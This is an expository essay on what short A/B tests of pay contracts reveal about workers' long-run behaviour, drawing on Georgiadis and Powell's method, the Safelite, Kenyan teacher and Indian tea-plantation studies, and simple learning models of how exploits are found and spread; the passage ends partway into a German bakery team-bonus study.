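# Short-run responses to a new incentive contract and behaviour after agents have adapted

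## What does an A/B test of a pay contract measure?

An incentive contract is a rule that bases pay on measured results. Examples include piece rates, sales commissions and bonuses for reaching a target. Economists call the party that sets the rule the principal and the person who works under it the agent. Much of their writing on these contracts deals with the problem that the principal sees the results but not the effort behind them. A salesman who sold little last month may have been idle or unlucky. Since the principal cannot pay for effort directly, she pays for results and counts on the agent to work harder to get them. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers train a system by rewarding it for measured results.

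A firm can use an A/B test to find out whether a different pay contract would serve it better. It randomly divides its workers into two groups, keeps one on the existing contract (the status quo contract), moves the other to a new one (the test contract), and compares their results. Random assignment matters because if the firm gave the new terms to volunteers, or to its best branch, it would be comparing different people as well as different contracts.

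The difference the firm finds is the short-run response to the new contract, which is the change in behaviour within the test window, the period over which the firm measures. If the firm then adopts the contract, it will eventually face adapted behaviour, meaning what workers do once further experience no longer changes their conduct much. Adapted behaviour may be better or worse for the firm than behaviour during the test. Workers may get better at the job, but they may also lose their initial enthusiasm or find ways to collect the pay without delivering what the firm wanted. A firm needs to know exactly what quantity a short test estimates to judge how informative the result is about the long run.

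### The piece rate

Georgiadis and Powell (2022), in *A/B Contracts*, give the clearest account of that quantity. The two economists, both at Northwestern University, begin with a company that hires teenagers each summer to sell kitchen knife sets door to door. The company earns a gross margin of m on each set and pays the seller a piece rate of α. If sellers average a sets, expected profit per seller is

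Π = (m − α)a,

and a slight increase in the piece rate changes profit by

dΠ/dα = (m − α)(da/dα) − a.

The product (m − α)(da/dα) is the gain from extra sales. The a subtracted at the end is the cost of paying more for every set that the teenagers would have sold anyway. The company can get m, α and a from its books, but not da/dα, the number of extra sets a seller will sell for each dollar added to the rate.

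Suppose the margin is $30 a set, the piece rate is $10, and the average seller sells 20 sets a week. Raising the rate by $1 costs the company $20 a week per seller on existing sales, while each additional set brings in about $20. The raise therefore pays for itself only if it leads the average seller to sell more than one extra set a week.

The company can't tell from its sales records how sales would change with the pay rate, because the records only show what teenagers sell at $10 a set. Georgiadis and Powell compare this to a manager who knows today's price and sales and wants to know what a price change would do. The company could in principle calculate the effect, but it would need to know how much the teenagers dislike the work and how much extra effort improves their chances of a sale. It can estimate the effect without knowing either by running an experiment. It raises the rate for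 a random half of the sellers, then divides the difference in average sales between the two groups by the size of the raise to estimate da/dα.

### From one test to every small change

A simple piece rate has only one number to adjust, but most real contracts have more. The company might add a bonus for a good week or a higher rate after the twentieth set, and it could vary each of these in many ways. Each variation seems to need its own experiment, since each might provoke a different response.

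Georgiadis and Powell's main result is that one test is enough to evaluate any small change to the contract, if the principal knows the agent's taste for money. They derive it in the standard model of hidden effort, which Bengt Holmström set out in 1979. Effort has no natural unit in this model, so a denotes both effort and the average output it produces. Effort a imposes a private burden c(a) on the agent, which rises more and more steeply as effort increases. His actual output x also depends on luck, and f(x|a) is the probability of each output level given his effort. The contract pays him w(x), which he values at v(w(x)), where v captures his taste for money, including how much he dislikes risk.

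The agent keeps raising his effort until a little more of it would cost him as much as it brings him. What it brings him is his marginal incentive:

I = ∫ v(w(x)) f_a(x|a) dx.

f_a is the rate at which the probability of each output level changes as effort rises. The marginal incentive, I, is strong when extra effort makes well-paid output levels more likely and badly paid ones less likely. Effort settles where its marginal cost equals the marginal incentive, c′(a) = I.

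So a change in the contract can affect effort only by changing the marginal incentive, I. A bonus and a higher piece rate that add the same amount to I produce the same extra effort. To predict the response to any small change, the principal therefore needs to know how strongly effort responds to the marginal incentive, da/dI, and how much the change would alter I.

She can get both from a single test. She sets the distribution of output under the test contract beside the distribution under the status quo contract and sees which levels of output have become more common. Dividing those shifts by the rise in average output gives her f_a. From f_a and v she calculates how much the test contract added to the marginal incentive, and dividing the observed rise in effort by that amount gives her da/dI. For any other small change she works out the effect on I from the same f_a, and multiplies:

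da (new change) = [da (test) / dI (test)] × dI (new change).

Suppose the company raises the piece rate from $10 to $11 for half of the knife sellers, and weekly sales are as follows (the figures are again invented).

| Sets sold in the week | Share of sellers at $10 a set | Share of sellers at $11 a set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25% |
| 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 30 | 30% | 35% |

Average sales rise from 20 sets to 21, while weekly profit per seller goes from $400 to $399, so the higher piece rate roughly breaks even. The company has also learned that one more unit of effort moves five sellers in a hundred from a 10-set week to a 30-set week. Assume that the teenagers care only about their expected earnings. The extra dollar per set then added 0.05 × $30 − 0.05 × $10 = $1 to the marginal incentive, and sales rose by one set. Suppose the company instead offered a $20 bonus, which it has never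 tried, to anyone who sells 30 sets. The bonus would also add 0.05 × $20 = $1 to the marginal incentive, so it should bring one extra set a week. The higher piece rate cost $20 a week per seller, while the bonus would cost $6 because only 30% of sellers reach 30 sets. Treating the bonus as a small change, the company should gain about $14 a week per seller.

In the general case, the principal searches over all small adjustments to the contract for the one that raises profit fastest while leaving the agent at least as well off as before. Georgiadis and Powell show that this is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

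### Large changes

All of this holds for changes small enough that f_a and da/dI stay constant. Firms usually want to make larger changes, which require Georgiadis and Powell to make two further assumptions about how to extrapolate from the two contracts in the test.

One assumption concerns output. Each additional unit of effort must shift the probabilities of the various output levels in the same pattern, however hard the agent is already working. Formally, f(x|a) = g(x) + a·h(x), and the two distributions from the test are enough to recover both g and h. The other concerns the cost of effort. A given percentage increase in the marginal incentive must always produce the same percentage increase in effort, so that

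ln a = β + ε ln I.

The test supplies two points on this line, which fix β and the elasticity ε.

The cost assumption fails for a flat wage. The formula predicts no effort because a flat wage gives no marginal incentive, but people on flat wages do work. To fix this, Georgiadis and Powell add a constant to I for whatever else motivates the agent, such as interest in the task, but they then need data from a third contract to estimate the constant. They also need more test contracts when the agent divides his effort between several things, such as quantity and quality, because a contract that rewards one may draw effort away from the other. Differences between workers matter less. If all workers share the same elasticity, group averages give correct predictions, and in an example with widely varying elasticities the error stayed below 0.2%.

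### The check on real data

To test the method on people, Georgiadis and Powell used an experiment from DellaVigna and Pope's *What Motivates Effort* (2017), run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The 9,861 participants alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys as fast as they could, scoring a point for each pair. Each participant received $1 for taking part and was randomly assigned to one of 18 treatments, each with a different inducement to score. Seven of the treatments differed only in the money offered.

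| Payment on top of the $1 fee | Average points |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 |

These results already make a fair case for testing over guessing. DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast them, after showing them the averages for no payment, 1 cent and 10 cents per 100 points. The experts' average forecast was least accurate for the payment of 1 cent per 1,000 points, where it was more than 200 points too low. That payment raised scores by 24%, but about 35% of the experts expected it to put people off so much that they would score less than people who were paid nothing extra. A simple model in which people weigh pay against effort, fitted to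 the same three averages, predicted an average of 1,893 points, ten away from the actual average.

Georgiadis and Powell treated pairs of paid treatments as if each pair were a firm's A/B test, and used each to predict average scores in the remaining treatments. The mean error was 0.66% when they predicted one piece rate from two others, and 2.28% when they predicted between piece rates and bonuses. Average scores differed between treatments by 6.40%, so the predictions within piece rates removed most of the uncertainty and those between contract types removed a good part of it. The results barely changed when they assumed somewhat more or less risk aversion.

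The 2.28% combines two quite different figures. Predictions of piece-rate scores from bonus data had an error of 0.99%, while predictions of bonus scores from piece-rate data had an error of 2.71% and were consistently too low. Georgiadis and Powell trace this to how people behaved under a bonus. In their model, the agent chooses his effort once, at the start, but the participants could see a running score and a countdown clock, and many of those working for a bonus kept going until they had just passed 2,000 points. DellaVigna and Pope, who tracked effort minute by minute, found that effort in the bonus groups fell substantially in the last three minutes. So even within a very short task, people adjusted to the particular shape of the contract in a way that the piece-rate data did not show.

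In a second exercise, Georgiadis and Powell estimated how much money the method would make for a firm. They fitted a fuller model to all seven treatments, assumed a profit margin per point, and calculated the best possible contract. They then calculated the contract a firm would choose if it had seen only one pair of treatments. On average, the firm with one test captured about 68% of the available profit gain. Most of the shortfall came from paying too much for the effort it obtained, and the rest from aiming at too little effort. The 68% figure hardly changes with the assumed margin, but it is entirely calculated, because no participant worked under any of the recommended contracts.

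Key-pressing may be too easy a test, because effort in it responds weakly to money. Raising the piece rate tenfold, from 1 cent to 10 cents per 100 points, increased scores by only 7%, and small prediction errors are easier to achieve when scores vary little. Georgiadis and Powell therefore repeated both exercises on a task with more room for variation, in which people copied occupations from wartime enrolment cards and could choose to do up to 20 extra cards. Average output on this task differed by 31.93% between treatments. The mean prediction error was 5.14%, and one A/B test captured about 75% of the available gain.

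### Ten minutes

Each participant did the key-pressing task once, for ten minutes. This was long enough for Georgiadis and Powell to test whether the response to one contract predicts the response to another. It cannot show how behaviour under a contract develops over months, because there was no later session to compare with the first. Participants also had little room to improve at the task, whereas a door-to-door seller can spend a whole summer improving her pitch.

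DellaVigna and Pope found that overall effort stayed roughly level from minute to minute during the ten-minute task, and suggested that fatigue and learning by doing might have offset each other. There is no reason to expect the two to stay in balance in a longer job.

DellaVigna and Pope prohibited automated scripts, but they had to drop 48 workers who scored above 4,000 points, most likely with the help of software. A pilot had established that nobody can physically score more than 3,500 in the time allowed. Economists would call this gaming the contract. Such a script is an exploit, a way to raise measured results without raising what the principal values. Removing the 48 was right for a study of human effort, but it was possible only because their scores were impossibly high. A firm whose workers padded their results by 10% could not detect the padding this way and would count it as effort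 in its test.

Repeating the experiment with new people also does not show how behaviour changes as they adapt. DellaVigna and Pope (2022), in *Stability of Experimental Results*, report a near-perfect replication of the typing results, with the same pattern across demographic groups. They found quite different results when they changed the task, mostly because the new task added noise. The replication is good evidence that people's behaviour in their first ten minutes under these contracts is similar from one sample to the next, but a firm choosing a contract for next year also wants to know how the same person will behave in their hundredth hour.

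### Agents who are already best responding

Georgiadis and Powell state that their analysis requires data from nonstrategic agents who are best responding to the contract they face. "Nonstrategic" means that workers do not adjust their behaviour during the test to influence what the firm does afterwards. They might otherwise hold back to avoid being given worse terms later, which economists call the ratchet effect. "Best responding" means that each worker has already found the level of effort that suits him best under the new contract, which is the condition c′(a) = I in the derivation. If workers are still adjusting when the test ends, the effort the firm observes does not satisfy this equation, and the da/dI it calculates reflects their response partway through the adjustment.

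Workers can also satisfy the equation every day and still change their behaviour, because the cost of effort changes. Georgiadis and Powell note in a footnote that where learning by doing is an important source of productivity gains, the model needs a cost function with a term that depends on experience. Experience fits naturally in the cost function because the model measures effort by average output, and a seller who has learned a better pitch makes the same sales with less trouble.

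The footnote goes no further, but the consequence is easy to work out. Write the cost as c(a, k), where k is experience. Under the assumption about output that large changes require, the response of effort to the marginal incentive is one divided by the curvature of the cost function,

da/dI = 1/c_aa(a, k),

where c_aa is the second derivative of cost with respect to effort. This now depends on k. A test on people who are new to a contract estimates the response at low k, and without some further assumption about how cost falls with experience, the firm cannot calculate the response at high k from it. A larger sample would only make the estimate at low k more precise. The control group is of limited help too. Comparing the groups removes whatever affects both equally, a rainy week for instance, but it cannot show what sellers will eventually learn because the new contract has made it worth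 learning.

The difference could reverse the knife company's decision. Suppose that a $1 rise in the piece rate leads sellers to sell half an extra set a week in their first two weeks, and two extra sets a week once they know the work. A two-week test would correctly estimate that the new rate lowers profit by about $10 a week per seller during those first weeks, and the company would keep the old rate. But once sellers knew the work, the new rate would have raised profit by nearly $20 a week per seller.

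## Why can behaviour go on changing after the test has ended?

Adapted behaviour can also differ from the short-run response for reasons other than learning, fading enthusiasm and gaming. Workers may take months to rearrange their week around the job. Some may leave and different people may replace them, and colleagues, customers and rival firms may react to the new contract. Some of these changes raise the principal's profit after the test and others lower it, so a firm can't correct the test result by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

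### One test result, three outcomes

A small change in behaviour can reverse a decision. In a hypothetical example, a firm earns a margin of 10 on each unit before paying the worker. At a piece rate of 2, the average worker produces 100 units a week. The firm tests a rate of 2.20, and output rises to 105.

| Situation | Units recorded | Genuine units | Weekly profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
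| Old rate | 100 | 100 | 800.00 |
| New rate, during the test | 105 | 105 | 819.00 |
| New rate, workers later slacken | 102 | 102 | 795.60 |
| New rate, workers later improve | 108 | 108 | 842.40 |
| New rate, workers later pad their figures | 108 | 101 | 772.40 |

The new rate leaves the firm 7.80 a unit instead of 8, so it needs 800 / 7.80, or about 102.6 genuine units, to match its earlier earnings of 800. Output in the test was only 2.4 units above that. If workers slow to 102 units, the firm earns less than it did at the old rate, even though they still produce more.

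How long each phase lasts also matters. Suppose output stays at 105 for an eight-week test and then drops to 102. The firm gains 152 per worker during the test and loses 4.40 a week afterwards, so it takes about 35 weeks to lose the gain. A firm that wanted the new rate for a single summer would still profit from it.

Padding is harder to deal with because the firm's records show 108 units, just as they would if workers had really improved. From those records, the firm would calculate a profit of 842.40. But seven of the units are worthless, perhaps because they are sales to friends who will return the goods. The firm pays 2.20 for each of the seven and earns nothing from them, so its true profit is 10 × 101 − 2.20 × 108 = 772.40. It could discover this only by checking the units, not by recording output for longer.

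### Learning the job and learning the contract

Productive learning means getting better at producing what the principal values. Because of this learning, a short test understates the eventual gain: the firm pays the higher rate from the first day, but workers need time to improve.

Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that gains kept growing after a change in pay at Safelite, an American company that installs car windows. In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging $20 a window, with guaranteed pay of about $11 an hour. Output per installer rose by 29% at the switch, and the gain reached 55% after a year on piece rates, not counting the roughly 10% that a year's experience added under either scheme. A test that covered only the first few weeks would have measured about half of the later gain.

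It is less clear how much of the growth was learning. Lazear notes that weaker installers may have left faster under piece rates, which would raise the average without anyone improving. When he compared each installer's output before and after the switch, the average gain over the whole period on piece rates was 20%, less than even the initial 29% in the other comparison. So the rise from 29% to 55% can't be a typical installer's learning curve. Safelite also phased the scheme in over 18 months, starting in areas with lower wages, rather than randomising it.

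Adverse learning occurs when workers get better at raising their own pay at the principal's expense. It makes a short test overstate the gain from a new contract, because workers have had little time to find its weaknesses.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), in *Teacher Incentives*, followed a randomised programme in 100 Kenyan primary schools. A Dutch charity offered teachers in half of the schools prizes worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary for good average results in the district exams. It gave very low scores to pupils who missed the exam, to discourage them from dropping out. The charity planned the programme for one year, then extended it to a second. Teachers changed their behaviour mainly in the second year, once they had had time to learn how the scheme worked.

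Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two-thirds of the increase came from more enrolled pupils sitting the exams. The dropout rate did not fall. Pupils did better on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but their gains on separate exams were small and statistically insignificant. Teachers came to school no more often and set no more homework, but headmasters reported more exam preparation sessions, especially in the second year. If the charity had stopped after one year, as it first intended, it would have seen less of this extra preparation. The comparison between the two years is weaker than the overall result because one of the two districts held no exams in the first year.

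Calling all of this gaming would be too harsh, because getting pupils to turn up for an exam has some value, and parents may want the preparation, since exam results decide which secondary school a pupil goes on to. The teachers had learned which of the charity's aims they could meet with the least effort to earn rewards under the formula.

### First feelings and slow adjustment

People may also work harder for a while simply because a new contract pleases them. In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) hired students for six hours to enter library books into a database. Their posters promised $12 an hour, but some students learned on arrival that they would get $20. These students entered an average of 51.7 books in the first 90 minutes, compared with 40.7 for the students on $12. The groups did not differ significantly over the remaining four and a half hours.

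A second experiment, in which students collected donations door to door, showed the same pattern. Students given a surprise raise from $10 to $20 an hour collected $11.00 an hour before lunch, while the others collected $6.40. After lunch the figures were $7.03 and $6.63. With only 19 students in one experiment and 23 in the other, a small lasting effect could have gone undetected, but the large early one had clearly gone. The raise was not an incentive contract, because the students' pay did not depend on how much they did. They had no financial reason for the extra effort, which makes it easier to see the emotional reaction by itself.

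Because this kind of reaction fades, a short test overstates the gain. The reaction can take longer than a morning to fade. In *Anatomy of a Contract Change* (2014), tea pluckers on an Indian plantation produced 20–80% more in the month after their contract changed, then fell back. If workers instead resent a new scheme at first and then get used to it, a short test understates the eventual gain.

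Other changes come late because the worker has to spend money or rearrange other commitments to make them. A seller on a better commission might buy a van, give up a second job or arrange childcare for the evenings, when more customers are at home. None of this happens in the first fortnight, so a short test understates how much she will eventually respond. It usually understates the firm's gain too, but it can also miss a loss that develops slowly, as when machine operators on a piece rate gradually stop maintaining the machines.

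Workers can also raise their output at once but find they can't keep it up. Lazear cites Paarsch and Shearer's study of tree planters in British Columbia, who produced more on piece rates but tired more quickly. Salespeople can bring forward sales they would otherwise have made the next month. In both cases the test overstates the gain, because lower output in later weeks offsets some of the increase.

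### Who takes the job, and how others react

When a firm randomises its existing staff, it deliberately holds the workforce constant, so it learns nothing about who will apply for the job, or stay in it, under the new contract. A test of a piece rate therefore usually understates the gain, because fast workers earn no more than slow ones on an hourly wage and so have good reason to prefer a piece rate.

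At Safelite, output per installer was 36% higher under piece rates overall but only 20% higher when Lazear compared the same people before and after. He attributes the difference to changes in the workforce. The switch raised the number of installers leaving by about 0.7 percentage points a month on average, while making the most productive ones relatively more likely to stay. New recruits on piece rates produced only 5% less than longer-serving colleagues, a smaller gap than their lack of experience would have suggested. (Lazear's percentages are differences in logarithms, which are lower than ordinary percentages when gains are large. That probably explains why the published version, Lazear (2000), gives the overall gain as 44%.)

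The workforce can also change for the worse. A contract that rewards padding will attract people who are good at it, and honest workers may leave once they see colleagues earn more for doing less. A test on existing staff would then overstate the gain from the contract.

Colleagues who stay on their old terms may also react. Georgiadis and Powell point out that workers under one contract may resent learning that others have a different one. If workers in the control group slow down in protest, the gap between the groups widens and the new contract looks better than it is. A firm can avoid some of this by giving whole teams the same contract.

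Competition for the same customers has a similar effect. Suppose knife sellers on the higher rate each sell 102 sets instead of 100 by reaching households before sellers in the control group, who drop to 98. The test shows a difference of four sets per seller, but the company has sold no extra knives and would sell no extra if everyone had the higher rate. The bias is reversed where people work together. If a mechanic can work faster only when the colleague who fetches the parts does too, a test that gives the new contract to just one of them understates the effect of giving it to both.

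### Two rules of learning

Economists have simple models of how people learn from what they earn, and these help to explain why some adaptation takes days and some takes years. In one of the best known, Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, give each of an agent's possible actions a number called its propensity. When the agent takes action k and earns x, the propensity of that action rises by x and the others stay as they were:

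q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x.

The agent then takes each action with a probability equal to its share of the total:

p_k(t) = q_k(t) / Σ_j q_j(t).

Actions that have paid well become more frequent. Learning is fast at first and slows later, because each new payoff is a smaller share of the growing total. Psychologists had long observed both patterns in people and animals.

An agent following the rule can go a very long time without trying an action that has a low propensity. Suppose that a seller's usual routine earns her 1 a week and has a propensity of 9.9, while a better routine would earn her 2 but has a propensity of 0.1. She has a 1% chance of trying the better routine in the first week. Each week that she keeps to her usual routine adds 1 to its propensity and lowers that chance. She has about an 83% chance of going 50 weeks without trying the better routine, and by then her chance of trying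 it is down to 0.17% a week. A late discovery also changes her habits less. Trying the better routine in the first week would raise its probability from 1% to 17.5%, but trying it for the first time after 50 weeks would raise it to only 3.4%.

Roth and Erev also simulated variants of the rule. In one, any action whose probability falls below 1% is permanently dropped, so the seller would lose the better routine after a single week of not trying it. In another, a little of each payoff goes to neighbouring actions, so the agent keeps trying small variations on whatever already works. This describes much productive learning reasonably well, but an exploit may look nothing like the normal way of doing the job, so small variations would be unlikely to lead to it.

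A firm also cannot assume that agents have found what suits them best once their behaviour levels off. Roth and Erev compared their models with experiments in which people in four countries played simple games for money, ten times each. In one game, buyers bid for a single object. Theory predicts that if players care only about money, the price will rise to nearly the full value, and by the tenth round it had. In another, the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The same theory predicts that the proposer will demand almost everything, but after ten rounds the most common demand was still half in the United States and Slovenia, and 60% in Israel.

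The learning models reproduced both results. In simulations of the ultimatum game lasting up to a million rounds, players settled far from the theoretical prediction and began to approach it only after a very long time, if at all. A firm that waits for output to stop changing before taking its final measurement may be measuring a similar plateau.

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, allow agents to learn from actions they did not take. Each action j has an attraction A_j, and agents take actions with higher attractions more often. After each period the attraction becomes

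A_j(t) = [φ N(t − 1) A_j(t − 1) + w_j π_j(t)] / N(t).

π_j(t) is what the action paid, or would have paid, in that period. The weight w_j is 1 for the action that the agent took and δ for all the others. φ determines how quickly old attractions fade, and N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1 is a running measure of experience. If δ is zero, agents learn only from what they actually earned, as they do in Roth and Erev's rule. If δ is 1, a missed payoff counts as much as a real one. In the working-paper version, Camerer and Ho (1997) fitted the model to three sets of data and mostly estimated δ at around 0.5. Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, later replaced the main parameters with functions of the agent's experience, and their version predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original.

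Learning from missed payoffs is quicker, but only if the agent knows what the other action would have paid. If a colleague spent Tuesday in a richer neighbourhood, a seller can work out what she would have earned there. She can't do this for a trick that has never occurred to her, so δ is in effect zero for that trick, and she finds it as slowly as she would under Roth and Erev's rule.

Neither rule includes foresight. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, argue that models without foresight can predict human learning surprisingly well in some settings with several agents. But a worker who reads her contract carefully may spot an exploit without having tried anything, so the rules probably overestimate how long a determined person would take to find one. Machine-learning systems that learn by gradient steps follow different rules, but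 they also learn mainly from actions they have tried.

### Why small tests miss exploits

If exploits are hard to find, a test needs many people or a long time to turn one up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each agent has a probability of 0.0005 of finding a particular exploit in any given week, independently of everyone else. A firm puts 100 agents on the test contract for eight weeks, which gives them 800 chances between them. The probability that nobody finds the exploit is

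0.9995^800 ≈ 0.67.

The firm sees nothing wrong and extends the contract to 5,000 agents. The probability that at least one of them finds the exploit in the first week is

1 − 0.9995^5,000 ≈ 0.92.

Even if a worker finds the exploit during the test, the firm may not notice. If one worker in 100 pads his output by seven units, the group's average rises by 0.07 units, far too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between workers.

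This would do limited harm if everyone who found the exploit kept quiet about it. After a year, only about 2.6% of the workforce would have found it, whether the firm employed 100 people or 5,000. But workers can also learn about the exploit, and what it pays, by seeing a colleague use it. Suppose one of the 5,000 finds it, and from then on everyone who knows it shows it to one randomly chosen colleague a week. About half the workforce would know it after 12 weeks and over 90% after 15. One discovery is then enough for the exploit to spread through the firm, and each person added to the contract makes that discovery more likely.

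If one of the 100 test agents found the exploit in the first week of the test and others copied it at the same rate, about 60 would know it by the end of the eighth week. If each of them padded their recorded output by seven units, the average across all 100 would rise by more than four units, and a firm that looked only at its records could easily take this for a successful test.

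## Do workers' first reactions to a new pay scheme last?

Few studies follow workers long enough after a change in pay to show whether their first reaction lasts. In those that do, some early gains vanished within hours or months, while others held steady or grew. The most detailed record of a gain that vanished comes from the Indian tea plantation mentioned earlier, where supervisors weighed each plucker's leaf every day.

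### A pay rise on a tea plantation

*Anatomy of a Contract Change*, by Jayaraman, Ray and de Véricourt, describes how about 2,000 pluckers responded to a new contract in September 2008. Under the old contract, a plucker earned a fixed wage for each day she worked, plus a piece rate that rose in steps with the weight of leaf she picked. If she fell short of a minimum standard, she lost 0.40 rupees for each missing kilogram. The standard ranged from 23 to 33 kg, depending on the season and on whether she plucked by hand or with shears.

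Then the state government raised the minimum wage. Plantation owners went to court to stop the increase and lost, and the daily wage on this plantation rose by just over 30%, from 77.55 rupees to 103.76. The owners tried to offset the cost by making the two higher piece rates start at slightly greater weights, though the rates themselves stayed at 0.40, 0.55 and 0.85 rupees a kilogram. The new contract also dropped the penalty, which was a victory for the unions but meant that a plucker below the standard no longer earned anything by picking another kilogram.

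The new contract therefore weakened the marginal incentive for some pluckers and left it unchanged for the rest. In the standard model, their output should have fallen or stayed the same. Instead, it rose from an average of 30 kg a day in the last week of August to 55 kg in September. Over the same weeks a year earlier, output on the plantation had risen from 25 to 34 kg. At another of the company's plantations, 100 km to the north, which kept its old contract, output rose from 35 to 39 kg.

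### How large was the jump?

Estimates of the first jump range from about 20% to more than 80%, depending on what the researchers compare September with. The table shows the estimated rise in kilograms per plucker per day. The figures based on all of August come partly from the online appendix to *Anatomy of a Contract Change*.

| How the rise is calculated | Compared with the last week of August | Compared with all of August |
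|---|---|---|
| Simple difference in averages | about 25 | about 30 |
| Adjusted for rain, field and plucking method | 12.0 | 24.3 |
| Adjusted, minus the change on this plantation in 2007 | 6.1 | 18.8 |
| Adjusted for rain, minus the change on the other plantation | 13.3 | 22.6 |

The simple difference is too large because tea grows faster in September than in August. It falls by half, to about 40% of output in the last week of August, after adjusting for rain, which fields the pluckers worked in and their use of shears.

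The estimated gain depends just as much on the starting point. Output was unusually low in the first three weeks of August 2008, even after adjusting for rain. Contract talks had gone on for months, and some pluckers may have worked less hard because they knew a new deal was coming. If so, a comparison with the whole of August counts their recovery as part of the gain. Jayaraman and her colleagues prefer to compare with the last week of August alone, which avoids most of this problem.

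The lowest figure in the table, 6.1 kg, is a rise of 20%. Comparing only the days on either side of the change gives an even smaller jump of 4 to 5 kg, or about 15%, within two to four days. Output at the other plantation did not jump on that date. A reasonable estimate of the true first response seems to be a rise of 20% to 40%, which is still large for a contract that should have lowered output.

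### Why did they pick more?

Fear of losing a job that now paid better does not seem to explain why the pluckers worked harder. About 65% of them had permanent jobs, from which the company could not legally dismiss them. The output of these permanent workers rose by 13.9 kg, almost twice the 7.3 kg rise among seasonal workers, who needed the company to rehire them.

Supervisors may also have pushed harder after the penalty ended. They had little authority over pluckers who already met the standard, so Jayaraman and colleagues treat that group's 22% gain as not due to supervision. Pluckers who had been below the standard gained about 45%. If supervision caused all of the difference between the two groups, it accounts for about a quarter of the total rise. If it caused the weaker pluckers' entire gain, it accounts for nearly half.

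Several other explanations for the extra output do not fit the facts. The pluckers could not have been harvesting leaf they had left on the bushes in August, because shoots grow too old to use within five to seven days. Better food is unlikely to have made them stronger, because output rose before the company paid wages at the end of the month. Misreading the contract would have made them work harder only if they thought the piece rates had gone up, but the unions had been celebrating the end of the penalty.

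Jayaraman and colleagues conclude by elimination that much of the rise was an emotional or social response. The pluckers may have been grateful, or the change may have given them a temporary lift because it was new, but it isn't clear from the data which. Gratitude is a slightly odd explanation, since the law had forced the owners to raise the wage and they had fought it in court. But the owners also dropped the penalty, which the law had not required, and the pluckers may have seen that as generous.

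### Seventeen weeks later

Output stayed high for about five weeks and then began to fall. The gain relative to the other plantation peaked at 21.5 kg in the second week, then fell to 6.0 kg by the eighth week, though it rebounded to 9.3 kg in week 14. In the last two weeks it was about 2 kg and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

A firm that had tested this contract for only eight weeks would have expected a far larger gain than it eventually got. The weekly gains over the other plantation average 12.5 kg in those eight weeks, about 40% of the starting output, and 5.3 kg in the following nine.

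To check whether output had returned to what money alone would predict, Jayaraman and colleagues fitted a simple model to data from 2007. In the model, a plucker who picks y kilograms receives w(y) in pay and bears a cost for the effort. She chooses y to maximise

w(y) − (μ/θ)(e^(θy) − 1).

μ captures how hard the work is for a particular person on a particular day, and θ determines how quickly it gets harder as she picks more. Within any step of the pay scale she picks until one more kilogram costs her as much effort as it earns her, so that

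piece rate = μe^(θy).

The model also includes a penalty for falling below the standard, which represents pressure from supervisors. It reproduced the 2007 data closely, giving an average of 32.65 kg compared with the actual 32.39 kg.

The researchers then put the new contract into the model and changed nothing else. In the first four weeks after the change, pluckers produced about 20 kg a day more than the model predicted. The gap fell to about 10 kg in weeks five to eight and to roughly 5 kg after that. By week 17, actual output was statistically indistinguishable from the prediction.

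This is fairly strong evidence that the early goodwill wore off, because the researchers had fitted the model before applying it to the new contract. But the good match depends mainly on a single week, when the plucking season ended, and output may still have been falling. Supervision may also have kept output up. In week 17, pluckers who had been below the standard in August were still producing about 6 kg more than before the change, while the stronger pluckers had lost their whole gain.

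A more basic weakness is that nobody randomised the contract. Every plucker on the plantation moved to it on the same day, so anything else that happened there in September 2008 could have affected the result. The two comparison series help, but neither is a perfect control. The comparison with 2007 is especially erratic, giving a gain of 19 kg in week 5 and a loss of 22 kg in week 11. The contract also changed several things at once, so the study can't separate the effect of raising the wage from that of removing the penalty.

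### Gifts and losses

The students in Gneezy and List's experiments, who got a surprise raise for a one-day job, lost their extra enthusiasm much faster than the workers in the tea study. The experiments were randomised but very small, while the tea study was large but observational. They therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Gneezy and List suggest that people first respond to a raise in the heat of the moment and then adapt to it.

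They also conclude that the raise was a poor use of money. Over the whole day, the students paid $20 an hour collected about $9.00 an hour, or 45 cents per dollar of wages, while those paid $10 collected about $6.50, or 65 cents per dollar. Even before lunch, when the better-paid students were most energetic, they collected 55 cents per dollar of wages, against 64 cents for the others. A firm that looked only at the morning's collections would have seen a 70% gain and might have missed that the raise was already losing it money.

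A third study, by Bellemare and Shearer (2009), cited by Jayaraman and colleagues, followed workers for two weeks and found that a gift raised their output only on the day they received it. It is unclear why the tea pluckers kept up their effort for weeks. Perhaps they were paid monthly and saw the full size of the raise only in their first pay packet, long after the students' reaction would have ended. This is a guess, and differences in the work or in the size of the raise could matter just as much.

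Some psychological responses to pay do not wear off quickly. Jayaraman and colleagues mention as an exception Hossain and List (2012), *The Behavioralist Visits the Factory*, which described the same bonus to workers either as a reward they might earn or as money they would lose if they performed badly. Describing it as a loss had an apparently persistent effect on productivity.

### A bonus for bakery teams

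The gains at Safelite, the car-window company in Lazear's study, kept growing for a year after the switch to piece rates, although changes in the workforce may explain part of that growth.

In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015) ran a cleaner test at a German bakery chain, randomly giving a team bonus to 97 of its 193 shops from April to June 2014. A shop that met its monthly sales target received €100 for its staff to share in proportion to their hours. Each percentage point above the target added €50, up to a maximum of €300. These sums were small, since an average shop had seven employees and monthly sales of about €27,000.

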